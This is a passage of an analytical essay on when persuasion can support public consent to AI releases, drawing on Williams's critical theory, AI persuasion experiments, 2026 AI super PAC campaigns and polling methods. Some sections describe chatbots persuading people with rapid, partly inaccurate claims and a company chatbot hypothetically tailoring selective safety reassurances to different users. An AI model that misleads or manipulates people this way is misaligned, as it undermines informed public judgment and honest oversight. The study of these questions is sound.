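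Medicine goes further and treats persuasion as part of getting consent. *Autonomy, Beneficence, and Persuasion* argues that when a patient has withheld consent, legitimate persuasion, if it succeeds, is the key to obtaining it properly. A doctor who accepts a refusal of life-saving treatment without discussion may leave a simple misunderstanding uncorrected. But even after persuading the patient, the doctor still has to ask for consent. Operating on a patient who hadn't agreed would be battery, even if the doctor had won the argument.

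### What persuasion cannot supply

Companies often try to persuade the public after they have made a decision. If OpenAI released a model on Monday and started explaining it on Tuesday, the public could be pleased or annoyed, but the release would no longer depend on its permission. People can sometimes approve an act afterwards, but only while it can still be undone. A club treasurer who books a hall without authority can ask the members at their next meeting and cancel if they object. But a company that has let anyone download a model can't get the copies back, so a later vote against the release would change very little.

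Agreeing with a claim is different from giving someone permission to act. A patient can believe that an operation is safe and still not want it. Permission is given to a particular party and can have conditions and an end date, while a belief about safety has none of these, however many people share it.

Majority support for each of several claims doesn't guarantee majority support for a decision that depends on all of them. Suppose a campaign convinces 60% of the public that a model's safeguards work, and 60% that its benefits are large. As few as 20% might believe both. Lippmann described a related gap between agreeing and paying. He wrote that a nation might agree that higher freight rates would rescue the railways, but whether consumers would bear the cost depended on how much they wanted a new hat at the time, not on whether they had agreed nine months earlier.

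The persuader may also control what people hear. If a company runs 20 safety tests and publishes only the 14 that went well, a careful reader can weigh every published result and still reach the wrong conclusion. This is another reason to let an outside inspector see the full test records.

### Williams's critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams asked what people's acceptance of power is worth when the powerful have produced that acceptance. He began with how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation, which he called the first political question. A tyrant can secure order by terrorising people, but terror is one of the things politics was supposed to end. Williams therefore required a state to offer each person under its power a justification that makes sense in terms of their own beliefs and culture. The Spartans offered no such justification to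 the helots, the people they had enslaved, so he thought their relationship was closer to war than to politics.

A state that controls schools and newspapers could pass this test by teaching people to believe the justification. To prevent this, Williams added his critical theory principle. Accepting a justification, he wrote, "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that needs justifying.

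In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams explained how people could apply the principle to themselves. They start with a current belief, for example that the system is just, and ask why they hold it. They find that their instructors taught it to them, so they ask why they should trust the instructors. If the only answer is that the system appointed them and the system is just, the reasoning is circular. If someone discovers that she accepts a claim only because of another person's power, she has no reason to go on accepting it. The claim might still be true, but her acceptance isn't evidence for it.

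Much depends on the word "sole". If a woman learned at school that her country's courts were honest, and later won a case against the government, she now has her own reason to believe they are honest.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that Williams's principle finds domination where there is none. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong shared identity with the ruler, and they accept the ruler's authority purely out of loyalty. Power has produced their acceptance, so it fails the principle's test. But the ruler has used that power against the outsiders, not the insiders, and may be as blinded by loyalty as the insiders are. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who feels safer after a police officer arrests a violent man. She may even become careless about other dangers,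 but the officer hasn't coerced her.

He would therefore discount acceptance only if two conditions hold:

1. The power alone created the acceptance.
2. Its holder exercised it, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is at issue.

Censorship would still count, because a government that closes newspapers exercises power over their readers as well as their editors.

Aytac's revision makes sense for deciding whether a state dominates its citizens, but less so for deciding whether their approval is informed. Suppose a government bans foreign chatbots as a threat to the nation, and national pride then leads its citizens to support whatever their own country's AI company releases. The government may not have dominated them by stirring up their pride, but their support is not evidence that the releases are safe.

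Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, develops the principle in this second direction, as a test of evidence. A scholar might be the best judge of her own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely on the scholar's review of it. Similarly, powerful people are unreliable sources of the beliefs that keep them in power, whether or not they mean to mislead anyone. The greater their advantage, the more suspicious everyone should be. Rossi applies this to power that doesn't involve force, which is the kind AI companies mostly have. He argues that a belief with a bad origin gives people a reason to withdraw the support that rests on it, but that there might still be other arguments for the institution.

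Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, by contrast, follow Max Weber in holding that rulers can be legitimate even if they helped to create their own support, provided that their use of coercion fits the community's values and people believe it does. Greene argues that such legitimacy is valuable because it brings stability with little brutality, a benefit that people who have lived through a civil war may rate very highly. Rossi replies that, without checking how people came to their beliefs, nobody can distinguish such a government from one that has successfully disguised its domination. A company that wants to release a model has a weaker case than Weber's rulers anyway, because society won't fall into disorder if the company waits.

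### Does the principle rule out public education?

States force children to go to school, and schools teach them to respect the state. Williams's principle, read strictly, seems to invalidate the consent of nearly every educated citizen.

Newey (2019) presses this objection in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*. Schools also make children learn Boyle's Law about the pressure and volume of gases, and nobody thinks that compulsion makes the law doubtful. He also doubts that anyone can apply the principle, because it seems to require knowing whether people would accept their government if it had never influenced them. Who would accept it depends on which imaginary history one chooses, and Newey suspects that people will answer according to their existing politics. In a dispute about AI, critics of OpenAI would call its supporters brainwashed, and the supporters would say they had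 looked at the evidence.

The example of Boyle's Law is easier to answer than Newey suggests. A pupil can check the law with a syringe and a pressure gauge, and it doesn't justify the school's power over her. A lesson on why citizens should obey the government is more suspect on both counts. But it needn't be indoctrination if pupils also read the government's critics, and if they can later see whether courts rule against ministers and elections remove them. Rossi accepts that his version would question many familiar institutions, including states and families, and regards this as a strength. Most people will find that too sweeping, though he also says much of what societies pass on to their members is perfectly sound.

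His other point, that nobody can know what people would have believed in a different world, is harder to answer. It is a good reason to ask instead what information people actually had. An investigator can find out whether pupils had access to opposing books, and whether a company's customers had any source of information besides the company.

### When the chatbot makes the case

Suppose an AI company wants to release a more powerful model, and millions of people ask its existing chatbot whether this is safe. The chatbot explains the safeguards clearly and patiently to each of them, and many are reassured.

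Williams's own wording would rarely apply, because the company can't force anyone to believe its chatbot or to use it. It would apply to a welfare office that made claimants use a chatbot that also told them why the office's automated decisions were fair. Claimants who depend on the office for rent money and have nowhere else to ask are under the power that the explanation is meant to justify.

Rossi's version also covers the ordinary company. The company trained the chatbot, chose what it would know about the new model, and will profit if users approve. Newey calls this kind of situation a "power loop". When an authority tries to justify its power to the people subject to it, the attempt is itself a use of that power, which again raises the question of whether the power is justified. He doesn't think every such attempt fails. The chatbot's answer could be accurate and complete, but users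 can't establish that by asking it.

A chatbot differs in two ways from a company brochure, which would also be self-serving, though few people would call it sinister. Readers know that a brochure is an advertisement, whereas someone who has relied on a chatbot for her tax return and her daughter's homework may trust it on this subject too. Everyone gets the same brochure, so critics can read and answer it, but a chatbot can give a worried parent one argument and an engineer another, in conversations that critics never see.

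Outsiders could check some of this. An auditor could ask the chatbot about the release 500 times as an engineer and 500 times as a parent. If the chatbot mentioned a failed safety test in 480 of its answers to the engineer but only 90 of its answers to the parent, the company should have to explain the difference. Users can run a cruder check by asking the chatbot for the strongest case against the release and comparing its answer with what the company's critics have published.

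The company would also have to avoid overstating what the reassured users' approval shows. Suppose 620 out of 1,000 users approve of the release after talking to the chatbot, but only 410 still approve after reading a report by an inspector the company neither chose nor paid and listening to a critic. The company should then report 410 as the number who gave informed support.

### Five tests for a campaign

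The following tests identify permissible persuasion. A decision-maker whose campaign passes them all has treated people fairly and may then ask for permission. All the examples are invented.

| Test | A campaign that passes | A campaign that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People know who is speaking and what they stand to gain | An advertisement names the AI company that paid for it and says the company will earn money from the release | A doctors' group praises a medical model without mentioning that the company funds the group |
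| The claims are true and leave no false impression | "Testers got past the safeguards in 6 of 2,000 attempts", with a link to the full results | "No tester got past the safeguards", when the company counted only attempts in English |
| The opposing case is easy to find | The company's page links to its critics' main objections at the top | The company lets researchers test the model only if they promise not to publish criticism |
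| The decision is still open | A regulator will vote next month and can refuse, and the company has sold nothing yet | The company invites comments a week after releasing the model |
| Support survives the other side's arguments | 58% are in favour before a public debate, and 55% a month after it | 58% are in favour until they hear a critic for 20 minutes, and then 31% |

The company shouldn't judge its own campaign, just as an author shouldn't review her own paper. The tests should apply to opponents too. A campaign group that hides the fact that a rival company donated to it fails the first test, and a group that says a data centre is radioactive fails the second.

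Making the opposing case available requires giving critics enough time and access to prepare, though not equal time for every objection. A company that gives them a 300-page report on Friday for a debate on Monday lets them speak but doesn't give them enough time to prepare.

The last test is the most informative, but it is easy to misuse. People may abandon a sound opinion because a critic frightened them with a false story, so the critic's claims also need checking. Others pass only because they never listen to anyone. Anyone running the test should therefore ask participants to state the other side's best argument in their own words, and report separately on those who can't.

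## What persuasion does to opinion: experiments and campaigns

Those tests do not show how many people a campaign persuades. Anyone judging a claim of public support therefore also needs to know how far persuasion moves opinion and how long the effect lasts. Researchers know most about the effects of conversations with chatbots, because they can randomly assign people to have them. They know much less about the effects of political groups' 2026 campaigns over AI, even though those campaigns cost more than $100 million.

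### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A model then tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and they rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

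Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on the rating scale. This doesn't mean that nine more people in every hundred were in favour, because someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees, only less strongly.

Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's opinions about 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. At that rate, a company that moved its users' opinions by 10 points would keep about 4 points after a month, so a poll taken on the evening of the conversation would badly overstate the lasting effect.

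Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average, despite widespread worry that chatbots will tailor arguments to each listener. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently. The researchers also had a small, freely available model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign group with little money could do the same, so monitoring the largest AI companies wouldn't be enough to catch every persuasive chatbot.

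### Facts, true and false

The models used one of eight approaches. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the argument around the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out people's experiences and listens without judging them.

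Many of the facts were wrong, which makes this less reassuring, even if persuasion means offering reasons that people can weigh. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

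The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. In these conditions the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (almost 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company with a good case therefore has little to gain by lying. The number of claims seems to be what works, and models that make more claims get more of them wrong. Listeners would also struggle to notice the errors, because twenty-two claims in nine minutes is about one every 25 seconds, which is too fast to check even the true ones. This falls somewhere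 between persuasion and manipulation, because the chatbot gives reasons, but too many for anyone to weigh.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

A year later, several of the same researchers compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing on full pay, and could win up to £1,000. They still lost to the AI models, as did everyone else:

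| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

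Limiting the AI's speed and length made much more difference. The debaters typically wrote 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A government that used a chatbot to explain a proposed law could impose the same limits. The chatbot would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, which is a lot of influence to give one side of an argument. But people would have time to think about each reply.

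Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

These experiments paid people to take part. Outside a study, most people can leave the conversation when a chatbot starts arguing about a subject like planning law, and Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that few might choose to have long political conversations with one. If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points, 5% of the public talk to it, and 40% of the effect remains after a month, average opinion will have moved by 0.2 points at that time. A chatbot that people already use every day could reach many more people.

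Persuasion can also change what people do, and not always by changing what they think. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes conversations that raised the share of people signing real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, by more than 10 percentage points. The versions that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. People who learned more from a conversation tended to change their opinions more, but they weren't more likely to sign. A chatbot could therefore quickly gather signatures for a petition for or against an AI law without making many of the signers better informed or more convinced.

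### Do chatbots change minds the way deliberation does?

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to win. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics just want to talk something through, and that can change their minds too. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether this everyday influence resembles a kind that many people consider fair. They took as their standard the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and discussion. Their study had four steps:

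1. They took 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. Some concerned taxes, voting or energy, and others concerned how AI chatbots should behave.
2. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10.
3. They assigned each person at random to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with it. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.
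4. They asked for the ratings again, and compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

People who discussed their topic changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. These figures measure the size of each change but not its direction. If one person moves from 6 to 7 and another from 7 to 6, the average individual change is 1 point, but the group's average stays the same. The figures also include the small changes people make whenever they answer the same question twice. They therefore can't be compared with the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, which were average shifts in one direction relative to a control group.

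For the comparison with deliberation, Hewitt and colleagues used the net change on each proposal. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, and the link was statistically significant for both sets of questions. They found no such link among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered and merely using a chatbot didn't. (The control group was only a third as large as the other, so a weak link would have been harder to detect there.)

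People's views moved closer together in the original polls but further apart after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation, a measure of how far apart views are, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the conversations it rose by 0.11 on the general questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. This increase was clear when the researchers compared people before and after, but less clear against the control group. If the conversations had no effect on the spread, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the chats.

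Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots may flatter their users by agreeing with them, which strangers in a discussion group are less likely to do. A simpler possibility is that people in a group hear from others whom the decision will affect differently. A homeowner who wants cheap electricity might meet a woman whose house shakes at night because of a data centre's generators, rather than just read a chatbot's description of her situation.

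The study gives some evidence against the fear that popular chatbots push people in arbitrary or partisan directions. It is weaker evidence that their influence is legitimate, because people can reach the same opinion in good and bad ways. A hospital chatbot that invented a statistic to persuade patients to accept a useful scanner might raise average support as much as a discussion group that used real results. The study acknowledges that chatbots may change minds by different means from deliberation. It also says that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls, and that a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll by supplying a fact that the briefing left out.

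Their other reservations matter especially for AI. Someone has to choose what goes into a deliberative poll's briefing, so the standard can't be completely neutral. All the data came from Americans. The polls also become outdated, since people who discussed chatbots in 2023 were thinking of much weaker systems than today's.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as more accurate and enjoyable than others. A user's impression of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it has influenced her. The similarity also means that comparing chatbots wouldn't reveal a bias they all share, such as one in favour of releasing more chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues say that influence that departs from the polls would be especially worrying if it profited the model's maker.

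### Arguments about AI policy

Experiments on messages for or against AI regulation provide less evidence. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier studies and concludes that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. Support also depends on how the regulation is presented and whether people trust the institutions involved. These findings suggest that campaigners will win more support by describing a welfare claimant who lost her benefits through a software error than by warning about "AI risk" in general, but they don't show how much more.

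Another kind of experiment varies the policy instead of the argument. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that showed people two proposals at a time and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether a government or technology firms would write them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Varying these features lets researchers estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's appeal. The results can help someone design a law, but they don't show whether an advertisement would change people's minds. Because people answer immediately, the method also can't show whether any effect would last.

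*DeliberationBench* comes closer, since half of its topics concerned rules for chatbots. But its participants had a balanced conversation, and the researchers measured opinion only immediately afterwards. A campaign group can't use these studies to predict how many points its advertisements would move opinion on AI regulation, or how much of that shift would last until polling day.

### Two campaigns, one industry

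Political groups still spent heavily in the 2026 midterm elections for Congress. The two main networks of AI groups worked largely through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules. Both get much of their money from people who build or invest in AI.

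| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and race results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

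The amount Leading the Future raised is harder to establish. In April 2026 the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) puts its funding from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders at $125 million, while Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million for the whole network. Some of the $140 million may have been pledged but not paid, since NDTV Profit describes it as money committed and reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested.

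Campaign spending is easy to count twice because committees transfer money to each other. Leading the Future gave $20 million to Think Big, its committee for Democratic candidates, which spent $18.5 million on races. Adding the two figures would overstate campaign spending by $20 million. Both networks also include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, so no total from public records is complete.

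Public First's nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. That condition limits Anthropic's direct role but may change little, because the nonprofit can cover other expenses with Anthropic's money and spend other donors' money on elections. Koltai found that the nonprofit gave more than $24 million to three super PACs.

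Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having fought "against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and a Republican in Texas for being a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

This makes sense if a group mainly wants to influence politicians. A candidate who wins with a group's help has a reason to listen to it, and politicians who see the group spend millions against a colleague have a reason to fear it. But winning this way doesn't give the candidate a mandate on AI. People who voted for a "MAGA warrior" may have strong views on AI regulation, but they didn't express them by voting for him. The money also doesn't guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than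 $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary there. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and he lost. His loss doesn't show what effect either group's spending had, because we can't know how he would have done without it. He might have lost by more without Public First's help, for example.

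The two groups' records in the table aren't a fair test either, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed only candidates who were certain to win would have a perfect record without changing any votes. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

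### Who is really speaking?

The groups also tried to influence opinion on AI directly, sometimes without making clear who was paying. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Their links passed through an internet address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. Most of the posts didn't say they were paid for, but one did and named Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future.

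The links are good evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but much weaker evidence of who hired it. The firm works for many clients, some with conflicting aims, and it declined to comment. Some of the posts attacked OpenAI, whose president funds Leading the Future. One labelled advertisement is therefore not enough to show that all 80 influencers worked for Build American AI.

Undisclosed payments to influencers may well be legal. The Los Angeles Times article *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* (2026) reports that no federal rule makes influencers disclose that a campaign has paid for a political post, although California requires it. But undisclosed payments fail the test that people should know who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain. Sponsors are paying for the trust of an influencer's followers, who trust her partly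 because she seems to be giving her own opinion.

Anonymous accounts raise the same problem. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link Leading the Future to several accounts that mocked the industry's critics. One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It switched to posting constantly about AI around the time the group began campaigning. The timing justifies an investigation, though it could be a coincidence.

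Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to recruit them, and that the ads had drawn 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026. If nearly all the supporters came from the ads, each cost a little over a dollar, and about one person signed up for every 20 to 25 views. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list was approaching a million. Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, dismissed it as "vaporware", a term for software that a company advertises but never delivers.

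Carson's group is a rival, and paying to recruit people doesn't make their support fake, since charities and political parties also advertise for members. But it is unclear what these people thought they were supporting. Some advertisements asked them to help America "beat China" or said that "Congress must act now", which could easily attract someone who wants strict AI laws. Yet the recruiting group's model letter asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Transformer also criticises Public First for presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

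An independent pollster could settle much of this by contacting 1,000 randomly chosen people on the list, describing the group's policies and funders, and asking whether they still wanted to belong. If 700 did, Build American AI could reasonably claim about 350,000 informed supporters out of 500,000. Without such a poll, the list shows only that half a million people gave their contact details after seeing an advertisement.

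### Why the data centre polls don't measure the advertising

Americans' opposition to local data centres rose sharply during 2026, while their views of AI in general hardly changed. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July, 61% opposed building new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March, and support fell from 21% to 14% (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). In the summer survey, 39% expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 42% in the spring. People who used AI many times a month or almost daily were about as likely to oppose a local data centre as people who never used it.

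These figures can't show whether the industry's advertising failed or its opponents' advertising succeeded, because the survey didn't record which advertisements people had seen. Build American AI also announced its main data centre campaign only after the interviews had finished. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that the group had about $50 million and would argue that America could build the infrastructure to lead in AI while protecting communities and the environment. An affiliated super PAC that supports data centres didn't start advertising until mid-October, after the July interviews.

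In the meantime, protesters had also rallied in dozens of states, and more people had seen construction begin near their homes. Support for data centres had also begun to fall well before Annenberg's two surveys. Change Research (2026) reports that support for building them across the country fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% in April 2026. Its question was about the whole country, so its figures shouldn't be combined with Annenberg's.

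Comparing results from different pollsters can even suggest a change that didn't happen. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% were opposed, when Annenberg's figure was 49%. Gallup offered four answers, all for or against. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and a quarter of them chose this in the summer. Someone who compared Gallup's March figure with Annenberg's July figure would think that opposition had fallen by 10 points, when it had been rising.

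Even accurate polls before and after a campaign can't show its effect by themselves, because opinion also changes for other reasons. Suppose a group picks 20 of 40 similar towns at random and advertises only in those. Opposition to data centres starts at 50% in every town, then rises to 58% in the towns with advertisements and 62% in the others. The advertisements left opposition about 4 points lower than it would otherwise have been, but a pollster who looked only at the towns that received them would see an 8-point rise and conclude that the campaign had backfired.

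Build American AI planned to begin its advertising campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Comparing those states with the rest of the country would be misleading, because a group advertises where it expects the strongest opposition or the best chance of winning. The group could have chosen at random which towns in those states saw its advertisements first and asked an independent pollster to publish the results. Its donors and the public would then know how much of any new support had come from the campaign.

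## What surveys of public acceptance can show

Companies and campaigners often cite a single poll as proof that the public accepts or rejects a plan for AI. To judge such a claim, readers need to know the exact question and the answer choices.

### Three American polls

In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called it too fast.

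About a week earlier, CBS News and the pollster YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

Fox News (2025) had asked 1,001 registered voters the previous December what the top priority of American AI policy should be. They could choose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Careful development was the choice of 80%, and 19% chose rapid advancement.

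All three results seem to show that the public wants to slow down, but the 80% is so high in large part because that question had no middle option. Fox News (2026) offered a middle option six weeks later, when it asked how quickly the use of AI was moving, and about three in ten voters chose it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey that also let people say they weren't sure.

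| Poll | Rapid, or too slow now | About right | Careful, or too fast now | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 19% | not offered | 80% | 1% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 6% | about 30% | 60% | not reported |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 2% | 19% | 63% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 8% | 27% | 64% | not reported |

If AP-NORC had not offered "about right" as an answer, the 27% who chose it would have had to respond differently, and the share answering "too fast" could have been anywhere from 64% to 91% without anyone changing their mind.

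The Fox question from December is also flawed because each answer combines two ideas. A voter who wants rapid progress for medical research and doesn't care about China has no answer to pick. Also, almost nobody opposes "careful" development. An engineer at OpenAI could choose that answer and believe the company is already doing it.

"Too fast" is vague in a different way, because it covers both people who would ban AI and people who only want schools to wait a year before buying chatbots. The CBS poll would contradict a campaigner who quoted AP-NORC's 64% as support for a ban, and a company that quoted the CBS poll as approval would have to explain the 64%.

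The polls also seem to conflict on China because people can want both a lead over it and strict rules. Most people in the CBS survey wanted to stay ahead of China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead.

### Europe and Asia

The European Union's 2026 Eurobarometer survey included a better version of the Fox question. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 80% of Europeans agreed that AI development should be carefully regulated for safety, "even if this means that AI developers face some constraints". Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, "even if this means some safety risks". Each answer included a downside, so people knew they were giving something up, but not how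 much. "Carefully regulated" could also mean anything from a warning label to a licence for every new model.

*UK Compass* draws on a survey that made 2,774 British adults choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including copyright and access to health service data. They chose safety on all six. RAi UK (2026) also found people becoming more cautious in a June survey of 2,055 adults, although they acknowledged AI's benefits. DIGIT reports on another British survey that asked about something closer to consent, in which half the public said they didn't feel represented in decisions about AI. Making AI safer wouldn't resolve that complaint, because it is about who makes the decisions.

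Opinion in much of Asia looks different. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI varies widely within the region. A KPMG study from early 2023, summarised in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), found that 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to do so, compared with 70% in India, 60% in Singapore and 47% in Japan. The Japanese figure was close to those for the United States (49%) and Britain (45%). The researchers collected these answers in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and opinion may have changed a lot since.

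The Chinese figure is also hard to interpret because some people may have been sincerely confident, while others may have thought it unwise to tell a stranger that they weren't. Even the sincere answers would raise Bernard Williams's question about how far the government had produced that confidence, since it controls most of the news people see.

### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters report a margin of error because another random sample would give a slightly different result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* give some answer, the margin is

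1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Multiplying by 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The margin is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually set *p* at 0.5. For the 2,051 people in the September CBS poll, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,051), or 2.2 percentage points.

CBS reported a margin of error of 2.5 points, and weighting accounts for the difference. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of the people who answer, the pollster counts each young man twice. This corrects the balance but makes the result depend more heavily on a few people's answers. CBS News (2026) explains how it allows for this in the notes to a May poll, in which some answers had a weight of 0.1 and others a weight of 5. CBS multiplies the margin by √(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. In the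 September poll, this factor was about 1.16, so the 2,051 weighted answers were about as informative as 1,540 unweighted ones.

A survey with a bigger sample can have a bigger margin of error. AP-NORC interviewed more people than CBS but reported a margin of 2.9 points, where the simple formula, which ignores weighting, would give 2.1. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports 2.2 points for a weighted survey of 2,000 people. The simple formula gives the same figure, so the real margin was probably larger.

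National polls are also weak evidence about the views of small groups, even if those groups bear most of the risk. If 2% of the people in the CBS sample worked in hospital IT departments, that would be 41 people, and the margin of error for them would be about 15 points before weighting.

Margins of error don't cover mistakes in the question. The two Fox polls' results for caution were 20 points apart, and chance could explain a gap of only about 4 points. CBS warns that its margin also leaves out bias in who joins its panel, which interviewing more people would not remove.

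### Answers without opinions

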